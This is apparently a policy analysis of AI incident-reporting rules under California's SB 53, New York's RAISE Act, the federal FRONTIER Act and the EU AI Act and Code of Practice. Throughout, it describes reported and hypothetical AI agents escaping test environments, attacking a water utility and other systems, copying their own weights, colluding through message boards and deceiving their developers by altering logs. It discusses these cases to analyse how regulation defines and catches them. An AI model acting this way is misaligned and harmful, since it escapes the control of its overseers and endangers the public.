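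This view also assumes that companies hold back reports because they fear the consequences. If a company doesn't notice its agents escaping, or stays silent to protect trade secrets, the state's promise not to fine it won't make it report more. Investigators also need logs complete enough to reconstruct what an agent did, and developers have to act on the findings even when that slows them down or costs them money. The Washington collision is a reason to doubt that developers will act unless someone can make them.

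## The view that reporting duties should stay narrow and uniform

Supporters of emergency triggers and supporters of independent investigations both want companies to report more events. Many investors, trade groups and federal politicians would rather limit the duty to a short list of grave incidents, under one rule for the whole US or the whole EU. They partly cite cost and competition, but their best argument is that an office receiving too many reports may overlook an emergency.

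### Who wants narrow or uniform rules

When California adopted SB 53 in September 2025, Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz called for "a national AI strategy that gives Little Tech a fair shot". The firm warned that the law could slow innovation and strengthen the largest companies, Jacobs reports in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*. Senator Ted Cruz, who wants to stop states from making their own AI rules, called a patchwork of standards "cataclysmic".

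The White House agrees with Cruz. In its plan for Congress, it says states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026)). In February it had told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill that gave large developers 15 days to report safety incidents (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). California already had the same deadline, so the speed of reporting was probably not the main objection.

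Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, takes a milder position. According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte*, he told a conference that the federal government "needs to go first and define where the lanes are" and that states should be free to legislate outside those lanes.

In Europe, the argument has been about the threshold for reporting. The software trade group BSA (2025) asked the European Commission to "ensure proportionality in what qualifies as a 'serious incident'" and to fit the new duty to existing EU reporting rules. When the Commission asked whether respondents agreed with the examples in its draft guidance, the banking association AFME (2025) answered "No". According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), companies have also complained that the vague terms in the definition of a serious incident make it hard to set up a reporting process.

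### How a wide definition produces false alarms

The first version of New York's RAISE Act defined "safety incidents" broadly. They included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at user request", if the event was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm (National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026)). An agent that books a hotel room nobody asked for has engaged in such behavior. Whether its developer had to tell the state would depend on how a lawyer read "increased risk", and a cautious lawyer would file the report.

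An example with invented numbers shows how this could affect the office that receives the reports. Suppose agents exceed their instructions 10,000 times a year, and five of these events are emergencies in which people will get hurt within hours unless someone steps in. A wide definition covers all five, along with 20% of the other 9,995 events. That makes 1,999 false alarms, or about 400 for each real emergency. A narrow definition covers only 0.3% of the harmless events, about 30, but misses two of the emergencies.

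| Rule (all figures invented) | Emergencies reported | False alarms | False alarms per emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide definition | 5 of 5 | 1,999 | About 400 |
| Narrow definition | 3 of 5 | 30 | 10 |
| Wide definition, urgent reports only | 5 of 5 | 100 | 20 |

The volume might be manageable. If an official needs two hours to check each report, 2,004 reports take about 4,000 hours a year. One desk staffed day and night provides 8,760 hours, and an office that responds to emergencies needs such a desk anyway. The harder problem is that an official who has opened 400 harmless reports since the last real emergency will tend to assume that the next one is harmless too.

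A question on the reporting form could also reduce false alarms without narrowing the law. Suppose the form asks whether the danger is continuing, and companies answer yes for all five emergencies and 5% of the harmless events they report. The official on duty then sees 105 urgent reports, including all five emergencies, while colleagues read the rest in office hours. This only works if companies answer accurately while the facts are still unclear, and a company that wants to avoid attention will be tempted to answer no.

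### Overlapping deadlines

In the water utility example, the engineer who spots the break-in is also the one who knows how to cut the agent off. From January 2027, her company might have to send reports to Cal OES, New York's DFS office and the EU's AI Office, as well as an urgent notice to a public safety agency. If each took her ninety minutes, the four would use up the six hours before the contaminated water reaches homes.

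No current law requires all the reports immediately, since even the urgent notice allows 24 hours. Reporting is a more serious problem when an incident lasts for days, because the same few people have to contain the AI agent, work out what it did and answer slightly different questions from several authorities.

Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, told a panel on 1 December that the real question is whether there is "a harmonized national approach or not". He gave the example of states that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Reporting deadlines don't clash in this way, because a company can satisfy all of them by meeting the shortest.

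The patchwork of state rules is also much smaller for incident reporting than for AI in general. Nathan Leamer of the industry-backed group Build American AI puts the number of state AI proposals and laws at about 1,200 (Semafor's *Debatable*). CCIA counted 1,134 bills introduced and 131 enacted in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The frontier safety laws at issue in Congress come from only three states, California, New York and Illinois. Butler (2025) argues in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that there is no evidence that AI companies cannot comply with existing laws. He runs EPIC, a privacy group that opposes federal efforts to override state law.

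Different forms and definitions still waste time, but authorities could fix this without making fewer events reportable by agreeing on one short form and accepting copies of it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Obernolte introduced in July with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, proposes a similar arrangement in which companies would report to the federal government and state attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports.

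### Early reports and state capacity

A report written in the first hours may be wrong, and an official who acts on it may stop the wrong system. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach became more serious over time. In July, the company first disclosed that models had escaped and attacked the platform. In August, its staff revealed that the models had also worked together through message boards, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

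In that case the early account left out something alarming, so waiting for a fuller report would have left officials uninformed for longer. Uncertainty is a much better reason to start with mild, reversible steps than to delay the report. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would have to report within 72 hours of learning enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred, and could amend the report later. That gives engineers time to rule out a faulty sensor, but it also lets the company judge when its belief is reasonable.

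The argument about state capacity is stronger. An AI agent that escapes in California can attack a hospital in Ohio. Cal OES has no authority over that hospital and no intelligence service to find out who else is under attack. Even Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's HB 286 and opposes broad federal pre-emption, told the December panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

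But no federal office is ready to take over. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days after enactment to set up a reporting system. If Congress blocked the state duties before that system was running, nobody in the United States would have to receive the reports. Some of the response will also always be local, because the people who can switch the water plant to manual control work there.

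### A uniform rule need not be narrow

People who want uniform rules usually want narrow ones too, but the FRONTIER Act combines a single national rule with a wider definition than California's. According to the California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 counts the theft of a model or a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The federal bill has no such condition and doesn't define "loss of control", so it could produce many of the false alarms that supporters of narrow rules fear.

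The July bill also shortened the deadline for an ordinary report to 72 hours. The discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June gave companies 15 days, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Both versions give companies 24 hours in urgent cases, as California does.

It would also give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power much like the one California is considering. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model after a preliminary determination that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". If there was no time to warn the company, the Secretary could issue the order before notifying it. The order would lapse after at most 45 days unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one. Courts could not intervene before the final order except on constitutional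 claims, so the company would have weaker early protection than under California's proposal.

The Under Secretary would have to review every developer's report, but a report would not automatically trigger an emergency order. An order would also require a catastrophic risk, which the bill defines using the same thresholds as SB 53. An agent that endangered thirty people would not meet those thresholds.

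### Where federal pre-emption stands

As of 2 December 2026, no federal statute overrides the states' incident reporting laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Since then the administration has relied on executive action.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these attempts. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the Justice Department to form a task force that would challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules can implicitly override conflicting state laws. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to do this. A court could still strike down a state law, for example because it burdens interstate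 commerce or compels speech, but that would probably take years.

The FRONTIER Act would go further, since its July text barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for incident reporting, risk transparency and outside audits. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers laws already in force, although the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53 and the RAISE Act among its targets. California's proposed 48-hour deadline would be a new obligation on almost any reading.

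Trahan has since changed her mind about how far the bill should go. On 19 November she published an outline that would make federal law a floor, so more protective state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would also widen incident reporting and that Obernolte has not signed on. A floor would probably let California keep a 48-hour deadline alongside the federal 72-hour one, which would give the industry much less of the uniformity it wants.

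Democrats will control both chambers from January, so a floor now looks more likely than a ban. But they will have only 56 Senate seats, and Obernolte says a substantive bill needs 60 votes. On the December panel, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year. California and New York will therefore probably keep receiving reports through most of 2027, unless a court intervenes.

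### OpenAI's change of position

On 21 August 2026, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major AI laboratory to do so, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for behaviour that could bypass an outside organisation's security and expose its confidential information. They would also have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development.

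Accounts differ on how large a reversal this was. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* points out that the company's letter to Newsom that August warned about the cost of fragmented rules but did not name the bill, and calls the change one of emphasis. OpenAI still wants a national standard, but it now hopes that states will adopt compatible rules that Congress can later copy, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism". Nathan Calvin, who has followed the company's dealings with the bill, wrote that this seems to him rather like normal federalism.

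The request is evidence against keeping California's threshold where it is. The company has good reason to prefer light rules, yet it concluded from its own incident that the law should cover that kind of behaviour. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, also considers the gap a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

OpenAI's wording is also evidence that a definition can be narrow without requiring an injury. It covers only breaking into someone else's system and exposing confidential information, so it would not cover the unwanted hotel booking. It may be too narrow, though. An agent that changes a water plant's chlorine dosing has got past the plant's security, but it may not have exposed any confidential information. Dropping the condition about confidential information would fix this.

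Critics suspect OpenAI's motives. An expert whom Quiroz-Gutierrez consulted said the rules could help the company keep its lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI said its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a smaller laboratory would find such costs harder to absorb. The criticism is somewhat persuasive when applied to compulsory monitoring and security, which need engineers and computing power.

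Andreessen Horowitz's worry about "Little Tech" is a reason to limit the expensive duties to large developers, as SB 53 partly does, but it has much less force against a duty to report. SB 53's computing threshold already excludes almost every startup, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford to file a report. The worry is not a good reason to exempt a small frontier laboratory from reporting an escaped agent.

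### Where the three views disagree

The case for narrow rules, the case for emergency triggers and the case for investigation give different answers to four questions:

- Do the legal definitions catch the dangerous events? Supporters of triggers and GovAI think they miss too many, while supporters of narrow rules fear that wider ones would bury the serious reports.
- Do reports arrive in time? This is decisive for anyone who wants officials to stop an incident. An investigator can use a report that comes a week late, and supporters of narrow rules would accept some delay for a more accurate account.
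- Do companies detect incidents and report them? GovAI's supporters worry that the threat of punishment will keep companies quiet, and supporters of triggers worry that companies will keep quiet without it.
- Can the recipient act? Critics of state laws doubt that a state office has the authority or skill to handle an emergency, while supporters of investigation want someone with the power to obtain evidence and follow up on the findings.

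## Which events count as serious incidents in EU law

Both EU reporting duties depend on the same definition. Article 3(49) of the AI Act describes a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these harms:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
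- the infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Almost any AI failure counts as an incident or malfunction, and the law requires only a loose causal link between the failure and the harm. In practice, whether a company has to report depends on whether the harm is on the law's list.

### Malfunctions and indirect causes

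In draft guidance on Article 73 published in September 2025, the European Commission says an AI system malfunctions when it fails to perform as intended or falls short of the performance its provider stated in the technical documentation. The draft draws no strict line between an incident and a malfunction. According to DLA Piper, its examples include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and temporary downtime. A hiring tool that goes offline for ten minutes has therefore malfunctioned, and by the same reasoning so has an agent that escapes its test environment.

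An AI system can cause a serious incident indirectly, through a human decision. In one of the draft's examples, an AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly and a doctor then gives the wrong treatment. If the patient suffers serious harm, the AI system's provider has to report the incident even though the doctor made the final decision. In another example, a recruitment tool discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, which infringes their rights regardless of who formally rejects them. Freshfields notes that people must have used the system for its intended purpose or in a way the provider could reasonably have foreseen.

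*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the draft guidance assumes one system failing on one occasion. It cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another and drove prices up without explicit coordination. The words "directly or indirectly" seem wide enough to cover such interactions, so the Commission could probably fix this in the guidance without changing the law. Such incidents could still go unreported, because each provider mainly sees its own system's logs and all of them may honestly conclude that their algorithms worked as designed.

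Their other main example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to each other and the market lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes. The Act's list of harms may be a bigger obstacle to counting this as a serious incident than the causal link. A fall in prices doesn't obviously damage anyone's property in the Act's sense, and if trading recovers quickly, the disruption is not irreversible.

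### How serious the harm has to be

The draft guidance sets a threshold for each kind of harm. Serious harm to health includes life-threatening illness, hospitalisation, temporary or permanent impairment and serious psychological conditions.

The infrastructure test is harder to meet because the disruption has to be both serious and irreversible. As Freshfields summarises the draft, a disruption is serious if, for example, it creates an imminent threat to life or public safety, destroys key infrastructure or disrupts social and economic activities. It is irreversible if operators cannot reliably restore the service without a long delay. Examples include a permanently disabled power substation, contaminated water or soil, and the loss of patient records. An AI failure that shut down every hospital computer in a city for a weekend would be serious, but it might not be reportable if the records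 survived and no patient suffered serious harm. Under the draft, a provider that cannot tell in time whether the disruption is irreversible should send an initial report anyway.

The Commission's draft guidance is narrower than the Act on fundamental rights. Article 3(49) requires every other harm except death to be "serious", but sets no such requirement for infringements of rights. The draft would make companies report only serious violations that affect many people. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) reads the draft similarly, as limited to large-scale and significant interference with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. If a bank's AI system unlawfully refused one customer a loan, the bank could cite the draft to justify not reporting it, but the wording of the Act would be against the bank.

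According to the draft, property damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the asset for its intended purpose, and the damage should also exceed 5% of the purchase price. For a €40,000 warehouse robot, the damage should exceed €2,000 and put the robot out of use. Whether environmental harm is serious depends on the original condition of the site and on how long the damage lasts, how far it extends and whether it can be reversed.

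### The definition requires actual harm

Under Article 3(49), an event is a serious incident only if it "leads to" one of the listed harms, so near misses do not qualify.

In the water utility example, Article 73 would not apply because the agent is in internal testing, but the facts still show how the definition of a serious incident applies to an early warning. When the engineer spots the break-in, nobody is ill yet. The infrastructure test comes closest to being met, because the agent has already disrupted the plant's operation and the draft guidance counts an imminent threat to public safety as serious. But the disruption must also be irreversible, and it probably is not if workers can flush the badly treated water out of the pipes by morning. The engineer would therefore have no serious incident to report until somebody fell ill, which would not happen if the utility acted in time.

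Arnold and Llerena make a similar complaint about American state laws. If companies report only after a disaster, they tell the government little that it doesn't already know.

The definition works better for products that fail repeatedly. Suppose 300 hospitals use the same system to read scans, and it misses a tumour at one of them. The report comes too late for that patient but could protect patients at the other 299. Product-safety law relies on this kind of warning, which Article 73 can also provide. Article 73 is much less useful for an AI agent whose first serious failure might also be its worst.

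### The guidance is still a draft

Article 73 gave the European Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on the reporting duty. The Commission published a draft eight weeks late, and companies could comment on it until 7 November. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026 and said substantial refinements were likely because the draft contained numerous placeholders.

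The Commission does not appear to have published that final version by early December 2026. The postponement of most high-risk rules may have made it less urgent. Companies have only the draft thresholds, including the narrow test for fundamental rights, and the Commission could still change any of them.

Even after the guidelines are final, a court could read Article 3(49) differently from them. Fernández Ashman and colleagues expected the guidelines to become binding in August 2026, but the Act describes them only as guidance to help companies comply.

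The draft does not cover providers of general-purpose models. They can use it as a reference point, as Latham & Watkins suggests, but the Code of Practice contains more detailed instructions for them.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. Under Commitment 9, signatories agree to track, document and report serious incidents. The Code sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for reporting particular events. Most of these events repeat the harms in Article 3(49), but the Code adds one, "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks".

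Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable computers. The Code defines exfiltration as the model itself or an unauthorised person accessing or transferring the weights or associated assets from secure storage. Because access is enough, a company would have to report an intrusion even if the intruder never finished downloading the weights. An agent that escapes onto the internet without accessing its weights has not exfiltrated itself, but if it attacks somebody's server, it may have caused the other kind of breach, a cyberattack.

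This addition matters most for early warning, because officials could learn of a theft or an attack before anyone is hurt. In the water utility case, a signatory would have good reason to treat the agent's break-in as reportable at 2.20 a.m., although it would have five days under the Code to send the report.

It is less certain that the Code can make a harmless cybersecurity breach reportable. Its glossary gives terms defined in Article 3 of the AI Act their statutory meaning, and "serious incident" is one of those terms. A company could argue that a breach counts only if it also causes one of the statutory harms. The Code's separate entry for breaches would then only shorten some deadlines. For example, a company would have to report a breach that seriously damaged property within five days instead of fifteen.

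The wider reading of the Code is more convincing. Theft of weights rarely injures anyone when it happens, so the entry would cover very little on the narrow reading. The Code also provides that signatories should interpret it in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. But the Code is voluntary and cannot change the Act. A signatory that hid a harmless theft would break its commitment under the Code, though the AI Office might struggle to prove that it had also broken Article 55.

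The wording also leaves some doubt about whether signatories must report the theft of model weights by human hackers. Signatories report a breach if the "involvement of their model" led to it. In such a theft, the hackers take the model, but the model does not cause the breach. The Code's definition of exfiltration expressly includes unauthorised actors, so the requirement was presumably meant to cover these thefts, but a company reluctant to report one could argue that it does not.

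### Unclear thresholds in practice

Two incidents involving OpenAI, which signed the Code in 2025, show how uncertain the threshold is. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about DseWiki, a German wiki for developers that thousands of agents had used as a noticeboard. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) finds it hard to fit this event into Article 3(49). Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account identifies a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

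The Code's cybersecurity entry is a more natural basis for OpenAI's report. According to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), some of the agents also tried to exploit security flaws in the site. Whether that made the episode a *serious* breach is debatable. The Commission has not said which provision OpenAI reported under.

Hennis thinks another part of the Code may have made reporting easier. Signatories recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", so a company can report a doubtful case without conceding that it broke the law.

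OpenAI did not file a formal report about another security incident, "RubyGems", although it was in contact with the AI Office about it. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be to require a report. The two incidents differ in ways that could justify treating them differently, but a more precise definition would make it easier to check OpenAI's decision.

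### Models in training or internal testing

The Code covers a model's development before release, but the Act probably does not do so fully.

In *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, a commentary on the Chinese website Huxiu, Zhang Ying (2026) concludes that the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, including incident reporting, presuppose a release. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market from its definition of a general-purpose model, and defines a "provider" as a company that places a model on the market. This is a problem because a laboratory's most dangerous model may be one that it is still testing.

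The Code is broader. Commitment 9, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and under one of the Code's recitals the lifecycle includes development before a model is placed on the market. A company could argue that incidents during development are still excluded because the Code borrows the Act's definitions, including the exclusion for research. This argument seems weak for a model on its way to market, because it would leave the recital's reference to development before release with no purpose.

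Taken together, the two texts lead to different answers depending on the model:

- **A test version of a model already on the market.** The company is already the model's provider, and the Code's glossary counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model. Both Article 55 and the Code probably apply.
- **A new model that the company plans to release.** A signatory has committed to report serious incidents during its development. Article 55 probably does not require a report until the company places the model on the market.
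- **A research model that the company never intends to release.** Article 55 does not apply. The Code asks signatories to consider models they are developing or using when they write their safety frameworks, but that is thin support for a duty to report.

The gap matters because companies can change their plans. A laboratory that cancels a release after a frightening test would have a better argument for not reporting it than one that went ahead. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that companies may not have to report future incidents, even though the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act.

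### Providers that have not signed the Code

For a provider that has not signed the Code, the wording of Article 55(1)(c) governs. It requires providers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The provider can choose another way to show that it complies, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

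A provider that has not signed the Code has to report fewer kinds of events. The Code's cybersecurity entry does not apply to it, so it only has to report what Article 3(49) covers, which probably excludes a theft of model weights that causes no harm. It also has no fixed deadline and only has to report without undue delay. Signing the Code therefore widens a company's reporting duty, which gives a company that wants to keep thefts quiet a reason not to sign.

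Every provider, whether or not it has signed the Code, must also keep track of incidents. This is difficult if it starts collecting evidence only after somebody has been hurt, because by then, according to the Code, it may have overwritten or lost the relevant information. A non-signatory that kept no logs of earlier failures would have trouble showing that it had met the statutory duty.

### Three invented cases

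The following cases apply the statutory definition and the Code to the same events, assuming that each model is on the EU market and that its provider has signed the Code.

| Invented case | Article 3(49) | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty AI system cuts power to 200,000 people for nine hours | Not reportable, unless the outage also causes death, serious injury or lasting damage | Same result, but reportable if the cause was a serious cyberattack by the model |
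| Hackers copy a model's weights and have not yet used them | Probably not reportable | Reportable on the better reading |
| An agent tries to copy its own weights, but an alarm stops it before it reaches them | Not reportable | Not reportable, but the company must track it |

In a hypothetical case, a software company's grid-control system, built on a general-purpose model, misreads a sensor and disconnects a district. The outage is serious because it disrupts social and economic life, but it is not irreversible because engineers restore the power by the next morning. If a power surge had permanently disabled a substation, the event would probably qualify as a serious incident. It would also qualify if someone had died because their home ventilator stopped.

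Even then, the software company might fall under Article 73's exemption for companies covered by an equivalent EU reporting law, such as the NIS2 cybersecurity directive. The report on the outage would then go to the sector's own authority. As worded, the exemption depends on whether the *provider* is subject to the other law. If only the grid operator is, the software company may still have to report a permanent loss of the substation.

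The model's provider faces the same "serious and irreversible" test under the Code. If the model had instead run an agent that hacked into the grid, the cybersecurity entry could apply no matter how quickly power returned. A nine-hour outage does similar immediate damage whether a bug or an attack causes it, but an attack may show that the agent could strike again elsewhere, which is a good reason to treat it differently.

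**The stolen weights.** The company discovers on a Thursday that hackers copied its best model on Monday. Nobody has used the copy yet, and the theft has not caused a death, an outage or pollution. It doesn't fit the draft guidance's test for property damage, because the company can still run its own copy. The theft might involve a breach of data-protection obligations if the files contained personal data, but the theft of weights alone does not establish that.

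Under the Code, the initial report has to describe the events, the model and the company's response, and include the company's recommendations to the authorities, if it has any. Such recommendations could make the report useful as a warning, for example if the company asked the AI Office to alert cloud providers that might unknowingly host the stolen model. The company can send the full analysis of the cause later.

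**The near miss.** During an internal test, an agent writes a program to send its own weights to a rented server, but an alarm stops it before it opens the secure storage. This is a near miss. If the agent had opened the storage, that access alone would have met the Code's definition of exfiltration.

The company must use information about near misses when it identifies the risks of its models. Hennis points out that near misses can also require an update to the company's report on the model. If this one suggests that the model's risks are unacceptable, the company must reassess its safety framework. If it changes the framework, it must give the AI Office the new version and explain the change within five business days of approving it. Officials might hear about the agent that way, although perhaps weeks after the test.

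The AI Office might learn of a failed attempt only if a later one succeeds. The company would then have to report any connected pattern of near misses, but it could leave this out of its initial report and include it in a follow-up.

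## Which events count as critical safety incidents in US state law

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in the same way, and most of the definition covers harm that has already happened. Under these laws, a company usually has to report a theft of model weights only once somebody has died or been hurt. A company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice probably has to report the theft even if nobody has used the weights yet.

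The definition comes from California's SB 53. The Act as passed, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that "results in death or bodily injury"
- harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury"
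- a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques" to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside certain tests and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Under SB 53, a developer must report incidents involving its frontier models wherever they happen, including at a bank or hospital that uses the model. But customers don't have to tell the developer about incidents, so the developer may never learn of some. For models below the 10^26 computing threshold, SB 53 only encourages reporting.

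### Stolen weights and loss of control

The weights clause doesn't specify who must take the weights, so it can cover an outside hacker, an employee or the model itself. It also covers tampering, such as secretly retraining a model to ignore its safety rules. But the theft or tampering must lead to death or bodily injury. One victim is enough, and the injury need not be serious. Financial loss does not count, so if a gang used a stolen model to empty 10,000 bank accounts, that would not make the theft reportable under this clause.

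Loss of control also counts only if someone is injured, and SB 53 never defines "loss of control". It could mean that a model does something its developer or user has not allowed or, more narrowly, that nobody can stop the model. If an agent driving a warehouse's forklifts ignored a speed limit and broke a worker's foot, and a supervisor switched it off at once, the accident would be reportable only on the wider reading.

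Plain errors are even harder to fit into the state definition. If a medical assistant built on a frontier model miscalculates a dose and the patient dies, the model has malfunctioned, which is enough for a serious incident under the EU's definition. In California, the developer could argue that nobody lost control of the model, because it was doing the doctor's task, only badly. That seems right on the ordinary meaning of the words. The state definition therefore misses many accidents that kill one person, as well as dangerous events that hurt nobody.

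### When a risk counts as catastrophic

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries are enough. The definition does not combine casualties with property damage, so a disaster with 45 deaths and $900 million in damage meets neither threshold.

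All of this harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

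The words "single incident" could matter a lot for fraud. An agent that tricks 50,000 people out of $30,000 each has stolen $1.5 billion, but its developer could argue that these were 50,000 separate incidents.

SB 53 excludes some risks however large they are. It does not count risks from information that people can already find in much the same form outside an AI model, such as in a chemistry textbook. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which could include military use of a model, and harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as a loss of property.

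The clause on realised catastrophic risks requires actual harm, but not necessarily an injury. An autonomous cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of equipment would qualify even if nobody got hurt. The clause is less clear about whether the harm must reach the catastrophic thresholds. If an agent's attack on a chemical plant could easily have killed 500 people, but a safety valve limits the harm to $40 million in fire damage, the incident arguably qualifies because the risk was catastrophic and some harm resulted. On a literal reading, however, the risk was that more than 50 people would be killed or injured, or more than $1 billion lost, and neither happened.

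SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally to serve its purposes, which supports the wider reading, but the literal reading seems more natural. If the literal reading is correct, Cal OES would almost certainly learn of the disaster from the news before it received a report under this clause.

### Deceiving the developer

The deception clause is the only one that an event can meet before anyone is harmed, so it comes closest to an early warning, but its conditions are strict.

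SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques", but they would naturally include deleting log entries or reporting that a task has stopped while continuing it. Breaking through a firewall in full view of the monitoring system would not count, because it deceives no one. The model must also deceive its own developer, so an agent that fools a bank's security team into giving it a password would not meet the test if it deceives only the bank. The clause probably covers failed attempts, because it refers to the purpose of the deception and does not mention success.

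Developers test whether a model will deceive them by giving it a reason and an opportunity to do so. Deception in these tests does not count as a critical safety incident, presumably because legislators did not want to discourage testing. But the exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". If a company is testing how well an agent can hack a practice network and the agent unexpectedly falsifies its logs, the exception should not apply, because the company designed the test to elicit hacking rather than deception. It also should not apply to deception during training or everyday internal use.

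A company could try to stretch the exception by describing a broad safety test as one that looks for deception among other things. It is also unclear whether the exception applies when a model that has to fool a simulated monitor as part of a test fools the company's real monitor too. The better view is that the real deception falls outside the exception, because nobody designed the test to produce it, but a court might disagree.

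The deception must also happen "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". A coding assistant's false claim to have checked its work would not normally meet this condition. A model hiding an attempt to copy itself to outside servers is a much stronger case, since evading control is conduct listed in the definition of catastrophic risk.

The wording gives little help with cases in between because it sets no baseline for the increase and no minimum size. Suppose a company estimates the yearly chance of a catastrophe from a model at 1 in 100,000, then raises the estimate to 3 in 100,000 after catching the model altering its logs. The risk has tripled, which sounds material, but the company's lawyers might call an increase of 2 in 100,000 negligible. Nobody can calculate such figures with much confidence, so the decision would depend on a judgment about what the model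 can do.

The developer first decides whether an incident qualifies, and often nobody else will review that decision. Companies use the state's form to explain why an incident qualifies, but a company that decides an incident does not qualify has no form to submit. SB 53 gives Cal OES no procedure for ruling on an event that a company has not disclosed. If the attorney general learns of the event some other way, the state can sue a large frontier developer for failing to report it, and a judge would have to decide what "materially increased" means. Smaller frontier developers have the same reporting duty but do not face this penalty.

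An engineer who disagrees with her employer can also go to the attorney general. SB 53 protects her from retaliation if her job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents and she has reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law.

Officials may learn of a doubtful case another way. Large developers must send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Their safety frameworks must explain how they assess this risk, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. A summary might therefore mention the altered logs, but perhaps months after the event.

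### The gap in the 24-hour notice

These limits also apply to SB 53's 24-hour notice for imminent danger, because the danger has to come from "a critical safety incident", so the event must already meet the definition.

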